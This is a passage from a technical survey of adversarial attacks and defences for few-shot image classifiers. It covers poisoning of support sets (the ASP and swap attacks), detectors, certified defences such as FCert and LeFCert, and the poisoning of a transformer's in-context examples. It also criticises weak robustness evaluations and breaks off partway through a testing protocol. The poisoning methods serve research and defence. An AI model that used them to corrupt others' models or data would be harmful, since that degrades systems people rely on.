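Altering the support set can spoil every prediction in the task, because the learner builds its classifier from those few examples, while altering a query image spoils only one. Attackers may also find the support set easier to reach, since people who need ten photographs of each class often download them, and anyone can post a photograph online. Security researchers call tampering with training data "poisoning". In few-shot learning, an attacker can do this after meta-training, without access to the much larger collection of base-class images.

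### One bad example among five

Suppose a head like ProtoNet's separates two classes using a single feature. Images of class A have values around 0 and images of class B around 10, both with a standard deviation of 2. With accurate class centres, the boundary lies at 5 and the classifier gets 0.6% of class A's queries wrong. An attacker now changes one support image of class A so that its feature value becomes −30, which a fragile extractor may allow even for a small change to the pixels. The image keeps its correct label. If the other support images of class A average 0, the damage depends on how many there are:

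| Support images of class A | Centre of class A | Boundary | Class A queries misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30 | −10 | nearly all |
| 5 | −6 | 2 | 15.9% |
| 1,000 | −0.03 | 4.985 | 0.6% |

Altering one image moves the class centre by that image's displacement divided by the number of examples, so having five examples gives some protection, though not much. In *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021) found that altering one of five support images misled a learner less often than altering all five.

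### Attacking through the adaptation

Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, designed an attack called adversarial support poisoning (ASP). The attacker collects some labelled images of the task's classes, the seed queries Q, and seeks to

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: the average over (x, y) in Q of L(A(θ, S + δ), x, y).

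Here δ contains a separate perturbation for each support image that the attacker controls. In ASP, δ changes the adapted parameters A(θ, S), whereas a query attack adds δ to x and leaves those parameters fixed. Each PGD step adapts the learner to the altered support set, computes the loss on the seed queries, and backpropagates through the adaptation to every altered image. The step then updates all of these images together, so their perturbations can reinforce one another.

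The swap attack is simpler than ASP. The attacker runs an ordinary query attack on some images, then places the perturbed images in the support set with their true labels. If a picture of a dog now has the features of a cat, it pulls the dog class's centre towards the cats. The swap attack takes much less computation than ASP because each perturbation is computed to fool a fixed classifier on one image, without regard to how the learner adapts.

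Oldewage and colleagues tested both on Simple CNAPs, a learner with a ProtoNet-style head and an 18-layer extractor. A second network uses the support set to compute how to rescale and shift the extractor's feature maps for the task. The tasks came from Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that combines several image collections, and had support sets of up to 500 images. The attacker knew the whole model and altered 20% of the support images in each class, by at most 5% of the brightness range (about 13/255). The table shows some of the results. "New queries" are images that were not used to compute the attack.

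| Dataset | Clean | ASP, seed queries | ASP, new queries | Swap, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| CUB (birds) | 71.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| MNIST (digits) | 90.3% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

ASP reduces accuracy on new queries to below 15% on the four photograph datasets, even though four fifths of the support images are clean. The swap attack lowers accuracy by 9 to 29 points. Handwritten digits are the most robust, as Omniglot's characters were against query attacks. Oldewage and colleagues report similar results for MAML and ProtoNet.

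### Why the simple attack transfers about as well

An attacker who cannot see the target model has to compute the perturbations on a substitute model, and they may not work on the target. Oldewage and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by altering half of the support images by up to 30% of the brightness range. This limit is nearly ten times the usual 8/255, though they call such changes mostly imperceptible.

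| Model that adapts to the altered images | Clean | ASP | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The substitute itself | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Same extractor, without the task-specific rescaling | 50.5% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
| Separately trained extractor, also without it | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |

Both attacks are much less effective on the other models, and ASP no longer outperforms the other attack. Oldewage and colleagues had expected the attacks to transfer, because adversarial images often transfer between networks. They had also expected ASP to keep its advantage, because it targets the way the head learns and all three models use the same kind of head.

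On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 10% of the range, the swap attack worked better than ASP against an unfamiliar model. It lowered the accuracy of a separately trained extractor from 45.7% to 35.7%, while ASP lowered it only to 41.8%. Oddly, the swap attack had little effect on the substitute model the researchers had used to compute it, lowering its accuracy from 54.1% to 50.9%.

One explanation the researchers considered is that the substitute and the target draw their class boundaries in different places. To correct for this, they relabelled the substitute's support images with the target's predictions. Accuracy on the separately trained extractor then fell from 43.9% to 19.2% under ASP and to 21.4% under the swap attack. The mismatch between the models therefore explains some of the attacks' lost effectiveness, but correcting it strengthens both attacks and does not restore ASP's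 lead.

The other explanation is that ASP overfits the substitute or the particular support set. Oldewage and colleagues tried starting ASP from ordinary adversarial images, exchanging the clean support images during the attack, and randomly switching off parts of the task-specific rescaling. None of these made ASP transfer significantly better than the swap attack. Perhaps ASP depends on how one extractor arranges the whole support set, while ordinary adversarial images exploit features that many networks share, but the experiments do not test this directly.

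### Whether training on attacked queries helps

These experiments do not show whether a model trained against query attacks, for example with AQ, also resists support attacks. Oldewage and colleagues attacked only learners without such training, as did the researchers who developed the detectors and certificates for support sets.

Training on attacked queries may also help against attacks on the support images, because it tends to reduce r, the furthest a permitted change to an image can move its feature vector. Altering T of a class's K support images moves the class centre by at most Tr/K, so a smaller r limits the damage. However, this argument covers only learners with a fixed extractor. In MAML and Simple CNAPs, the support set also changes the extractor, which gives the attacker a second way to affect predictions.

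The closest evidence comes from Goldblum and colleagues' MAML experiments. When an AQ-trained model adapted to attacked support images, its accuracy on attacked Mini-ImageNet queries stayed at about 23%. But those perturbations raised the loss on the support images rather than on later queries, so they were much less dangerous than ASP's.

### Detecting an altered support set

Another defence is to check the support set before using it. *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who alters all the support images of one class. The attacker wants the learner to misclassify that class's queries whichever other classes appear in the task, so the attack draws new classes and new queries at every step. The altered images then still cause misclassification in later tasks.

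It might seem enough to check whether a class's support images resemble one another, but the altered ones pass this check too well. In the 2021 paper, Tan and colleagues classified one support image of a class using the other four as its examples. With ProtoNet on Mini-ImageNet, accuracy was 67.9% for clean images and 99.9% for images altered by PGD at 12/255. The attack has apparently given all five images the same artificial features. The detector relies on these features being easier to destroy than natural ones:

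1. Set aside one of the class's support images and use the others as a small support set.
2. Record the class scores that the learner gives the image set aside.
3. Pass the other images through a filter and record the scores again.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores, and raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Tan and colleagues trained it on clean images to preserve both the image and its feature vector. The method needs no examples of attacks, because the defender can also set the detection threshold on clean support sets, for instance so that 5% of them cause a false alarm.

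Tan and colleagues tested ProtoNet and two other learners on 5-shot tasks from Mini-ImageNet and CUB. AUROC (50% for a random ranking) was at least 99.7% for PGD and between 94.2% and 99.9% for a second attack, which keeps the Euclidean length of the change small. Comparing only the predicted classes instead of the scores worked much less well. For ProtoNet on Mini-ImageNet, it reduced AUROC under the second attack from 97.3% to 55.8%.

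These results are for an attacker who alters all five images and does not try to evade the detector. Detection is less reliable when only one image is altered, partly because that image may be the one set aside and so escape the filter. An attacker who knew the filter could also look for perturbations that survive it. The method needs at least two images per class, so it cannot check a 1-shot support set.

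### Limiting the influence of altered examples

*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) provides a certificate for few-shot learners that use a pretrained feature extractor such as CLIP or DINOv2. The certificate guarantees that altering up to T support examples cannot change a given prediction. The attacker may replace those examples entirely and change their labels, so there is no perturbation budget for each example. The guarantee assumes that the query is clean and that nobody has tampered with the extractor.

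For each class, FCert measures the distances from the query's feature vector to those of the K support examples and sorts them, so that d₁ is the smallest and d_K the largest. It discards the K′ smallest and the K′ largest distances and averages the rest:

R = (d_{K′+1} + … + d_{K−K′}) / (K − 2K′).

The prediction is the class with the lowest R. ProtoNet instead averages the feature vectors and then measures a single distance, so one extreme example can move its result without limit.

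Suppose the five distances for the correct class are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and K′ is 1. Then R is the average of 2, 3 and 4, which is 3. An attacker who controls one example can raise R the most by replacing the nearest example with a copy of the farthest. The distances become 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and R rises to 4. Moving the nearest example to a distance of 1,000 instead would also give an R of 4, because FCert discards the largest value. A plain average of the distances would rise from 3 to about 203 with that move.

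In general, altering T examples of a class can at most shift the window of averaged distances by T places:

- highest possible R: the average of d_{K′+1+T} to d_{K−K′+T}
- lowest possible R: the average of d_{K′+1−T} to d_{K−K′−T}

Both limits require T to be no larger than K′, because otherwise an altered example with an extreme distance can remain after trimming. The prediction cannot change if the highest possible R of the predicted class is below the lowest possible R of every other class.

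If a rival class has distances of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, its R is 8, and one altered example can lower it only to 7. The correct class's R cannot rise above 4, so the prediction is safe even if the attacker alters one example in each class. With K′ = 2, FCert keeps only the middle distance. Two altered examples per class can then raise the correct class's R only to 5 and lower the rival's only to 6, so the prediction is still safe.

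If the rival class is closer, with distances of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the result depends on how the attacker may spread the changes. With K′ = 1 and one altered example in each class, both classes can reach 4, so the certificate fails. If the attacker can alter only one example in total, the comparison is either 4 against 5 or 3 against 4, and the correct class wins in either case.

Wang, Zou and Jia prove that FCert's certificate cannot be improved without further assumptions. Some attack that alters one more example than the certificate allows will change the prediction or produce a tie. FCert can tolerate changes to fewer than half of the examples in each class, which means at most two out of five or four out of ten, and it offers no guarantee for 1-shot tasks.

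### Adding the class names

FCert uses only CLIP's image encoder. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, add the text encoder, since an attacker who alters support images cannot change the vector for "a photo of a dog". Their method, LeFCert, gives each class the score

R = Σ p + λ · q · d(x, t),

where Σ p is the sum of the query's distances to the support images after trimming, d(x, t) is its distance to the class's text vector, and q is the trimmed average distance between the support images and that text vector. The constant λ sets the overall weight of the text, and the lowest score wins. Altered images can affect p and q, but the trimming limits both in the same way as in FCert.

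Lai and colleagues want the text to count for more when the support images match it, but their formula does the reverse, because q grows as the images move away from the text. The certificate holds whichever way the text is weighted.

Certified accuracy is the share of queries that the learner classifies correctly and whose predictions provably cannot change. Lai and colleagues measured it on 5-way 10-shot tasks with CLIP. Here T counts the altered examples across all five classes:

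| Dataset and method | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS, LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| TieredImageNet, FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| TieredImageNet, LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% |
| CUB, FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% | 0% |
| CUB, LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 50 queries, so a score of 70% has a standard error of about 6 points. In a larger test on CIFAR-FS, with 500 queries but a single support set, LeFCert's lead at T = 3 was even wider, at 96% against 61%.

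The drop to zero at T = 5 occurs because all five altered examples could belong to one class, and with ten examples per class the methods can discard at most four distances at each end. An actual attack would not necessarily make every prediction wrong.

The table lacks a baseline that uses only the class names. Such a classifier would ignore the support set, so its certified accuracy would be the same for every T. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of LeFCert's certified accuracy comes from the labelled examples.

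Two variants of LeFCert give stronger guarantees by modelling a more restricted attacker. The first takes into account that an attacker must choose one altered support set for all queries, whereas the basic certificate allows a different worst case for each. Certifying all 500 queries together at T = 4 raises certified accuracy from 90% to 94% on CIFAR-FS and from 71% to 85% on TieredImageNet.

The second variant assumes that the attacker can change each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.1. It averages the feature vectors of 1,000 noisy copies of an image, which limits how far such a change can move the average. With an added denoising network, the method certifies 48% of TieredImageNet queries at T = 7, where FCert and LeFCert certify none. The comparison is uneven, because FCert and LeFCert allow the attacker to replace images arbitrarily. A distance of 0.1 is also very small compared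 with the 4.6 that a budget of 8/255 allows in a Mini-ImageNet photograph. Certification is slow, taking about an hour for ten tasks, compared with 5.5 seconds for LeFCert.

### Altered examples in a transformer's context

For a transformer that learns in context, the examples in its input are the support set. Kumano's experiments altered the query and left these examples clean. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered the examples instead, in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. In their tasks, each example is a list of 20 numbers x with a label y = w·x. The model receives 40 examples and must predict the label of a new x without being told w. The attacker replaces one or more examples to make the model output a chosen value.

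For a linear transformer with a single layer, one altered example is enough. Training teaches this model to carry out something close to one step of gradient descent on its examples, which makes its prediction

ŷ = (c/M) · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x),

where M is the number of examples and c is a constant that depends on training. Every example adds its own term to the sum, and nothing limits the size of a term.

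Suppose M = 40, c = 1, and the other 39 examples produce a prediction of 2, while the attacker wants 10. If the altered example's features satisfy xᵢ·x = 4, it contributes 4yᵢ/40, so a label of 80 adds the missing 8. That label stands out, because labels in these tasks have a standard deviation of about 4.5. The attacker can instead keep an ordinary label of 4 and choose features with xᵢ·x = 80. Anwar and colleagues prove that such an attack almost always exists for any target value, and that either the features or the label can look ordinary. They attribute the weakness to the model not recognising and removing outliers, which ordinary least squares also fails to do. FCert removes outliers by trimming, but for classification rather than regression.

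Anwar and colleagues also used gradient-based attacks on larger, eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers. Altering the features of one example was enough to bring the output close to the target, while attacks on labels usually needed several examples. Deeper models were not consistently more robust. Longer contexts improved robustness when the attacker altered a fixed number of examples, but not a fixed share, as the class-centre calculation would suggest.

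Adversarial training made these models considerably more robust. At each training step, the researchers used five gradient steps to alter one or three context examples, then trained the model to predict the correct label despite the changes. Models trained with three altered examples also resisted attacks on seven. Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training to an ordinary model worked about as well as training adversarially from the start for 500,000 steps. Clean accuracy fell slightly with training on altered features and moderately with training on altered labels. Training on altered labels helped only modestly against altered features, and vice versa.

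In the image experiments of Goldblum and colleagues, by contrast, attacking the support set during training brought no benefit. But those experiments measured robustness to altered queries, whereas Anwar and colleagues trained and tested against altered examples. Their regression tasks are also far simpler than image classification, and resisting gradient attacks does not provide a guarantee like FCert's.

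## Tests that hide the gap and tests that expose it

A published robust accuracy depends on how researchers ran the test as well as on the learner they tested. Four papers report one for adversarial querying (AQ) on 5-way 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, and their figures range from 17.9% to 28.08%:

| Paper | Attacked | Clean | Budget | Attack | Feature extractor | Learner | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
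| Goldblum and colleagues | 17.9% | 21.42% | 8/255 | 20-step PGD | not stated | MAML | 150,000 queries |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | 20.52% | 41.48% | 8/255 | 20-step PGD | 18 layers | not given with the result | 1,000 tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | 24.9% | 29.6% | 2/255 | 10-step PGD | 4 layers | MAML | 2,400 tasks |
| Duan and colleagues | 28.08% | 34.69% | 2/255 | 10-step PGD | 4 layers | MAML | 2,000 tasks |

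The figures do not support any ranking of the models, even though the last row looks like the best version of AQ, because the attack budgets differ. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make every change that 2/255 allows and many more, so any given model scores at least as high at 2/255 as at 8/255. The two models tested at 2/255 could therefore be more or less robust than the two tested at 8/255.

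The two papers that use 8/255 cannot be ranked either, because the choice of network affects robust accuracy too much. When Subramanya and Pirsiavash ran AQ on five networks with the same attack, its 1-shot robust accuracy ranged from 9.80% on a 161-layer DenseNet to 23.81% on a wide 28-layer network. This 14-point range is larger than the 10 points separating the four papers.

The two papers that use a perturbation budget of 2/255 also use the same attack, network depth and learner, but their results differ by 3.2 points. With 2,000 or more tasks, sampling error is too small to explain this, so the difference probably comes from training.

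Subramanya and Pirsiavash also report the 24.9% figure, but they took it from Wang and colleagues, so it is still a single measurement. Their own method scored 30.77%, which is 5.9 points above that figure but only 2.7 points above the 28.08% that Duan and colleagues obtained.

### Stronger attacks on the same model

Holding the model fixed and changing only the attack shows how much a weak test can hide. Duan and colleagues tested each of their models with one-step FGSM, with PGD, and with the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which raises the best wrong class's score relative to the correct one's. Some of their results are:

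| Learner and test | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, 12 layers, 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, 2/255 | 70.18% | 19.22% | 7.18% | 10.28% |
| MAML, 4 layers, 5-shot CIFAR-FS, 8/255 | 65.63% | 18.18% | 0.70% | 1.22% |
| MAML, 4 layers, 5-shot Omniglot, 10/255 | 97.78% | 91.75% | 60.25% | 54.39% |
| ADML, 4 layers, 1-shot CIFAR-FS, 8/255 | 40.41% | 36.67% | 26.05% | 25.79% |
| AQ, 4 layers, 1-shot CIFAR-FS, 8/255 | 32.08% | 30.69% | 26.49% | 23.08% |

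On Omniglot, FGSM lowers the undefended learner's accuracy by 6 points, while CW lowers it by 43. For AQ on CIFAR-FS, the gap between clean and robust accuracy is 1.4 points under FGSM and 9.0 under CW. The ranking of methods also depends on the attack, as ADML leads AQ by 6 points under FGSM but trails it slightly under PGD.

Neither PGD nor CW gives the lowest score in every row, so a careful test runs both and counts only the images classified correctly under both attacks. For the 12-layer MAML, the share of such images could be from 0% to 7.18%, because the two attacks can succeed on different images.

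ADML is the best-known example of a defence that looked strong because the test was weak. Its accuracy was reported as 57.03% under FGSM, but was only 18.49% when Goldblum and colleagues reimplemented it and tested it with 20-step PGD.

The number of steps probably explains only part of this difference. The new implementation also had lower clean accuracy, 47.75% instead of 59.38%. In the 5-shot test by Duan and colleagues, with a four-layer network at 2/255, ADML scored 41.96% under FGSM and 35.90% under PGD. PGD's extra steps lowered its accuracy by six points but left it well above chance. ADML therefore seems to defend against small perturbations but fail at 8/255.

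### More starting points

PGD can get stuck from an unlucky starting point, where no small step raises the loss even though a successful perturbation exists elsewhere. If one run finds such a perturbation with probability q, then k independent runs all fail with probability (1 − q)^k. For q = 20%, one run fails 80% of the time, while 20 runs all fail only about 1% of the time.

Goldblum and colleagues repeated their 20-step attack on R2-D2 with 20 starting points per image. The 5-shot results were:

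| Training of R2-D2 | Mini-ImageNet, 1 start | Mini-ImageNet, 20 starts | CIFAR-FS, 1 start | CIFAR-FS, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ | 31.52% | 30.31% | 44.80% | 46.57% |
| Robust transfer | 25.33% | 19.75% | 33.33% | 33.17% |

On Mini-ImageNet, the extra starts made robust transfer misclassify 22% of the images it had classified correctly after one start, compared with only 4% for AQ. Robust transfer's accuracy under attack fell just below chance, and AQ's lead grew from 6.2 to 10.6 points. Testing with a single start can therefore overstate the robustness of both defences and distort the comparison between them.

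AQ's reported accuracy on CIFAR-FS rises by 1.8 points when the attack uses more starts. This result cannot be right as it stands, because more starts cannot raise the accuracy of the same model on the same images, and the increase is too large for sampling error. The two runs may have used different models or settings. Only the Mini-ImageNet result is therefore evidence that AQ withstands extra starts.

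Goldblum and colleagues also tried a multi-step version of FGSM with momentum. It was a weaker attack than PGD on CIFAR-FS, where it left AQ at 53.46%, almost nine points above the PGD result at the same budget. They also ran DeepFool, which looks for a nearby decision boundary and does not keep to the budget, so its scores are not comparable with the others. AQ scores 14.45% under DeepFool on both datasets, but its other scores differ by at least 13 points between them, so one of the two DeepFool figures may be a copying error.

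### Gradient masking

PGD, FGSM and CW all follow the gradient, so they fail if the gradient gives no useful direction, even though successful perturbations still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Multiplying a classifier's scores by a constant can hide the gap without making the classifier more robust. Suppose an undefended learner gives the correct class a score 5 higher than the next class, and someone multiplies all its scores by 30. Its predictions stay the same on clean and altered images, so its true robust accuracy does not change. But the lead is now 150, and the probability of the next class is about e⁻¹⁵⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss becomes exactly zero, so PGD stops changing the image, and measured robust accuracy rises sharply towards clean accuracy. Few-shot heads often contain such a scale factor. For example, R2-D2 learns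 one during training, and CLIP divides its similarities by about 0.01.

Masking usually produces results that should not occur with a working attack:

- Perturbations computed for another model do more damage than PGD on the model itself.
- A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack.
- Accuracy stays above chance however large the budget becomes.

Goldblum and colleagues checked for the first of these on 5-shot CIFAR-FS, using perturbations computed for a separate, adversarially trained 12-layer network. AQ scored 59.68% and robust transfer 42.02%. Both scores were higher than under PGD with the models' own gradients, as they should be. The undefended R2-D2 scored 0.00%, so the perturbations were strong enough for a meaningful check.

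*Improving Adversarially Robust Few Shot Image Classification With Generalizable Representations* reports an R-MAML model that was slightly more accurate under 20-step PGD than under FGSM. This failed check shows that the PGD score overstates the model's robust accuracy, but not by how much, so the model may still have some robustness.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, reduces the risk that one badly chosen attack decides the result. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the image survives all of them:

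1. APGD with the usual loss is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, so nobody has to choose a step size.
2. APGD with a different loss aims at individual wrong classes, one after another.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
4. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the model's outputs, so a masked gradient cannot stop it.

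The loss in the second attack corrects the scaling problem. In its simplest form it is

(z_w − z_y) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_w the highest score of any wrong class, and z₁ and z₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 9 and the next two classes score 4 and 2, the loss is (4 − 9) / (9 − 2) = −0.71. Multiplying every score by 30 leaves it at −0.71, so the attack still has a gradient to follow.

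AutoAttack requires some care on few-shot tasks because they have few classes. Its targeted loss uses the four highest class scores, so it works in a 5-way task but not in a two-class task like Kumano's. By default, AutoAttack also targets nine wrong classes, but a 5-way task has only four.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

AutoAttack assumes a fixed classifier whose outputs do not vary at random. Its three gradient attacks also need useful gradients. If a defence adds random changes or a cleaning step, the tester needs an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of that defence.

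If a defence shifts or perturbs its input at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, as in the adaptive attack on the anomaly detector described earlier. When a defence cleans the image, as DefenseGAN does, the attacker can run the cleaning step as usual, then compute the gradient as if that step had changed nothing. This approximate gradient often points in a useful direction because the cleaned image is similar to the original.

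The calibrated head of Subramanya and Pirsiavash takes the square root of every feature, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. Features that are exactly zero could therefore make the computed gradient useless, unless the attacker adds a small constant before taking the root. The method's accuracy falls to zero at large budgets, which suggests that this problem did not seriously weaken their attack.

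### When queries influence the classifier

In the tests described so far, the classifier depends only on the support set, so the attacker needs only the gradient of a fixed classifier. Transductive learners also use a task's unlabelled queries to adjust the classifier. They can be very accurate on clean images. In the comparison by Lee, Dam and colleagues, the transductive method TRIDENT scores 96.0% on clean 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, about eight points more than any other method. Some implementations of MAML also let queries affect one another by normalising the network's features over the whole batch of queries.

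For such a learner, the adapted parameters depend on all the queries X as well as the support set S, so they are A(θ, S, X) instead of A(θ, S). Changing one query then changes the classifier as well as that query's feature vector, so the gradient has to pass through the adaptation step. The attacker should also perturb all the queries together, because a change to one can cause an error on another.

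Suppose a learner uses one feature. Class A has a support image at 0 and class B one at 10. The learner assigns each query to the nearer support image, then recomputes each class centre as the mean of its support image and assigned queries. The queries from class A lie at 0 and 4, and the only query from class B lies at 10. The new centres are (0 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 1.33 for class A and 10 for class B. The boundary midway between them is at 5.67, and the learner classifies all three queries correctly.

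The attacker now moves the query at 0 to −12. The query stays in class A, but the class centre moves to (0 − 12 + 4) / 3 = −2.67 and the boundary to 3.67. The query at 4 then falls on the wrong side of the boundary, although the attacker did not change it. An attack that treats the centres as fixed would miss this change, because it would push the query at 0 towards class B instead of away from it. The measured robust accuracy of a transductive learner can therefore be too high even if the attack uses many steps and starting points.

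### The same symbol for different budgets

Perturbation budgets in few-shot papers differ by a factor of about ten. The mildest test by Li and colleagues allows changes of 0.003 of the brightness range (0.8/255), Wang and colleagues allow 2/255, and the usual budget is 8/255. An attacker limited to 0.003 cannot change an ordinary 8-bit image file, because the smallest possible step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Such a test applies only if the attacker can give the network values that an 8-bit file cannot store.

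The units of the budget also cause confusion. Duan and colleagues write theirs as "ε = 2", which must mean 2/255 if they follow the setup of Wang and colleagues. Many programs rescale images before passing them to the network, typically by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If someone applies a budget of 8/255 after this step instead of before it, the attacker can change the original image by only about 1.8/255.

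Comparing accuracy under attack across datasets can be misleading when the perturbation budgets differ, even if each budget is stated correctly. In the 5-shot tests by Duan and colleagues, AQ has similar accuracy under PGD on both datasets, but the budgets are far apart: it scores 37.21% on Mini-ImageNet at 2/255 and 35.08% on CIFAR-FS at 8/255.

A plot of robust accuracy against the budget avoids most of these problems. It shows whether a method leads at every budget or only at the chosen one. For example, training on tasks gave Li and colleagues a lead that nearly disappeared at their largest budget. Wang and colleagues plotted their results for budgets up to 10/255, and the plot shows that extra unlabelled training images help more as the budget grows. A single result at 2/255 would not have revealed this.

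### The grey-image check

A plot also allows a check that needs no second attack. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can set every value to 0.5, which turns all images the same grey. A classifier can give only one answer to identical images, so in a balanced 5-way task it is right for 20% of them. No model or defence can therefore have true robust accuracy above chance at this budget. If accuracy under an attack is higher, the attack has missed perturbations that cause errors.

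The attacker can remove most of an image's content with a budget well below 0.5. At 0.30, every value between 0.2 and 0.8 can become the same grey, while black can rise to 0.3 and white can fall to 0.7, so only the darkest and brightest parts remain faintly visible. The attacker can also make two photographs identical if their values differ by no more than 0.6 anywhere, and no classifier could then get both right if they belong to different classes. At 8/255, this is possible only for images that are already almost identical.

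### What a resilience of 0.30 means

*ANROT-HELANet* (2025) claims resilience to adversarial perturbations up to ε = 0.30. Taken as a budget for images, this would be 76.5/255, almost ten times the usual 8/255. Lee, Dam and colleagues report the following accuracies for their network on 5-way 5-shot Mini-ImageNet:

| Strength ε | With adversarial training | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
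| 0.10 | 78.0% | 50.5% |
| 0.15 | 73.9% | 40.4% |
| 0.20 | 70.3% | 37.5% |
| 0.25 | 68.6% | 36.6% |
| 0.30 | 66.0% | 35.6% |

Whether the grey-image check applies depends on what the attack changes. The paper's attack formula applies one step of FGSM to feature maps inside the network, after an attention module has processed them. However, the results heading describes the perturbation as applied to the images, and the paper does not separately describe the attack used in testing.

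If an attack changes feature maps, ε limits the change to the features rather than to the image. Multiplying those feature maps by 10 and having the next layer divide them by 10 leaves the network's answer to every image the same, so its robustness to changes in the image is the same too. But a step of 0.30 is then a tenth as large relative to the features, and measured accuracy under attack would rise. An ε of 0.30 therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed change that an attacker could make to the photograph. A change of 8/255 in the pixels could move the feature maps by far more than 0.30.

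If the attack changes the images, the check applies, and the defended network's accuracy would have to fall from 66.0% at 0.30 to 20% or less at 0.50. It drops by only 2.6 points between 0.25 and 0.30, and at that rate it would still be about 56% at 0.50. Accuracy could fall faster above 0.30, but the results stop there.

The results for the network without adversarial training show most clearly that the attack is weak. Its accuracy levels off at about 36%, well above chance, whereas one step of FGSM at only 2/255 reduced the 12-layer MAML of Duan and colleagues to 19.22%. An attack that leaves an undefended network with a quarter of its above-chance accuracy cannot show that a defence works.

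Other details support this conclusion. The score of 88.1% at ε = 0.05 matches the network's clean accuracy, including the reported error of 0.4 points, and is the same with and without adversarial training, so it may be the clean score copied into the table instead of a measurement under attack. Clean accuracy is also 1.4 points higher than that of an earlier version of the network without any robust training, while AQ lowered the clean accuracy of the three comparable learners by 15 to 18 points on the same benchmark. A defence could in principle preserve clean accuracy, but training against an attack too weak to force a trade-off would also preserve it.

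None of this proves that the network lacks robustness. A convincing test would run many-step PGD on the photographs, starting at a budget of 1/255, with gradients that pass through the whole network. The network draws some internal values at random. If it does so during testing, the attack should average its gradients over several draws.

### Error bars over tasks

Even a strong attack gives only an estimate, because researchers test on a sample of tasks. Goldblum and colleagues give a standard error of at most 0.13 points for their scores, which they compute from the number of queries:

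√(0.5 × 0.5 / 150,000) ≈ 0.13%.

This formula assumes that the queries are independent. But all queries in one task share the same support set and the same five classes. One untypical support photograph can spoil many predictions at once, and some sets of classes are harder than others. With T tasks of n queries each, the standard error of an accuracy p is

√( p(1 − p) / (T·n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ),

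where ρ is the correlation between the results of two queries from the same task. The formula of Goldblum and colleagues corresponds to ρ = 0.

The effect can be estimated from the intervals that Subramanya and Pirsiavash calculate over tasks. For AQ on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, they report a robust accuracy of 32.18% with a 95% interval of ±0.50 points, from 1,000 tasks. Accuracy therefore varies between tasks with a standard deviation of about 8.1 points. With the usual 75 queries per task, the standard deviation would be only 5.4 points if the queries were independent. The variance is about 2.2 times what it would be with independent queries, so the bracket in the formula is about 2.2 and ρ is only about 0.017.

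Goldblum and colleagues' 150,000 queries come from 2,000 tasks, at 75 queries per task. If accuracy varies between their tasks to the same extent, the standard error is 8.1 / √2,000 ≈ 0.18 points, and a 95% interval is about ±0.35. The printed ±0.13 is too narrow because it ignores the correlation between queries from the same task and covers only one standard error. An interval that narrow would contain the true value only about half the time.

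With the wider intervals, chance is still an unlikely explanation for the large differences, but it could explain some of the small ones. The difference between two scores with intervals of ±0.35 has an interval of about ±0.5, so the 0.38 points that R2-D2 lost when Goldblum and colleagues added denoising blocks could be chance. Duan and colleagues report robust accuracies of 28.12% for their two-shot method, 28.08% for AQ and 27.87% for R-MAML, without error bars, and these differences could also be chance. Wang and colleagues describe 23.04% as better than 22.9%, but a difference of 0.14 points from 2,400 tasks is no evidence of an improvement.

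Testing both learners on the same tasks gives a more precise comparison without more testing. The researcher subtracts one learner's accuracy from the other's on each task and computes the interval for the mean difference. If both learners tend to score lower on the same tasks, most of the variation cancels out. For example, with a correlation of 0.7 between their accuracies, the interval for the difference would shrink from ±0.5 to about ±0.27.

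Testing on more tasks does not remove every source of uncertainty. All test tasks on Mini-ImageNet come from the same 20 novel classes, so an interval over tasks does not account for other classes, or for variation between training runs. The two AQ results at 2/255 differ by 3.2 points, about ten times the half-width of such an interval, so training a model several times may be more informative than testing it on thousands more tasks.

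### A short protocol

A test that avoids these errors has seven parts:

1. Report the budget as a fraction of the original brightness range, together with the network, the learner and the attack settings. This prevents comparisons between results from different tests.
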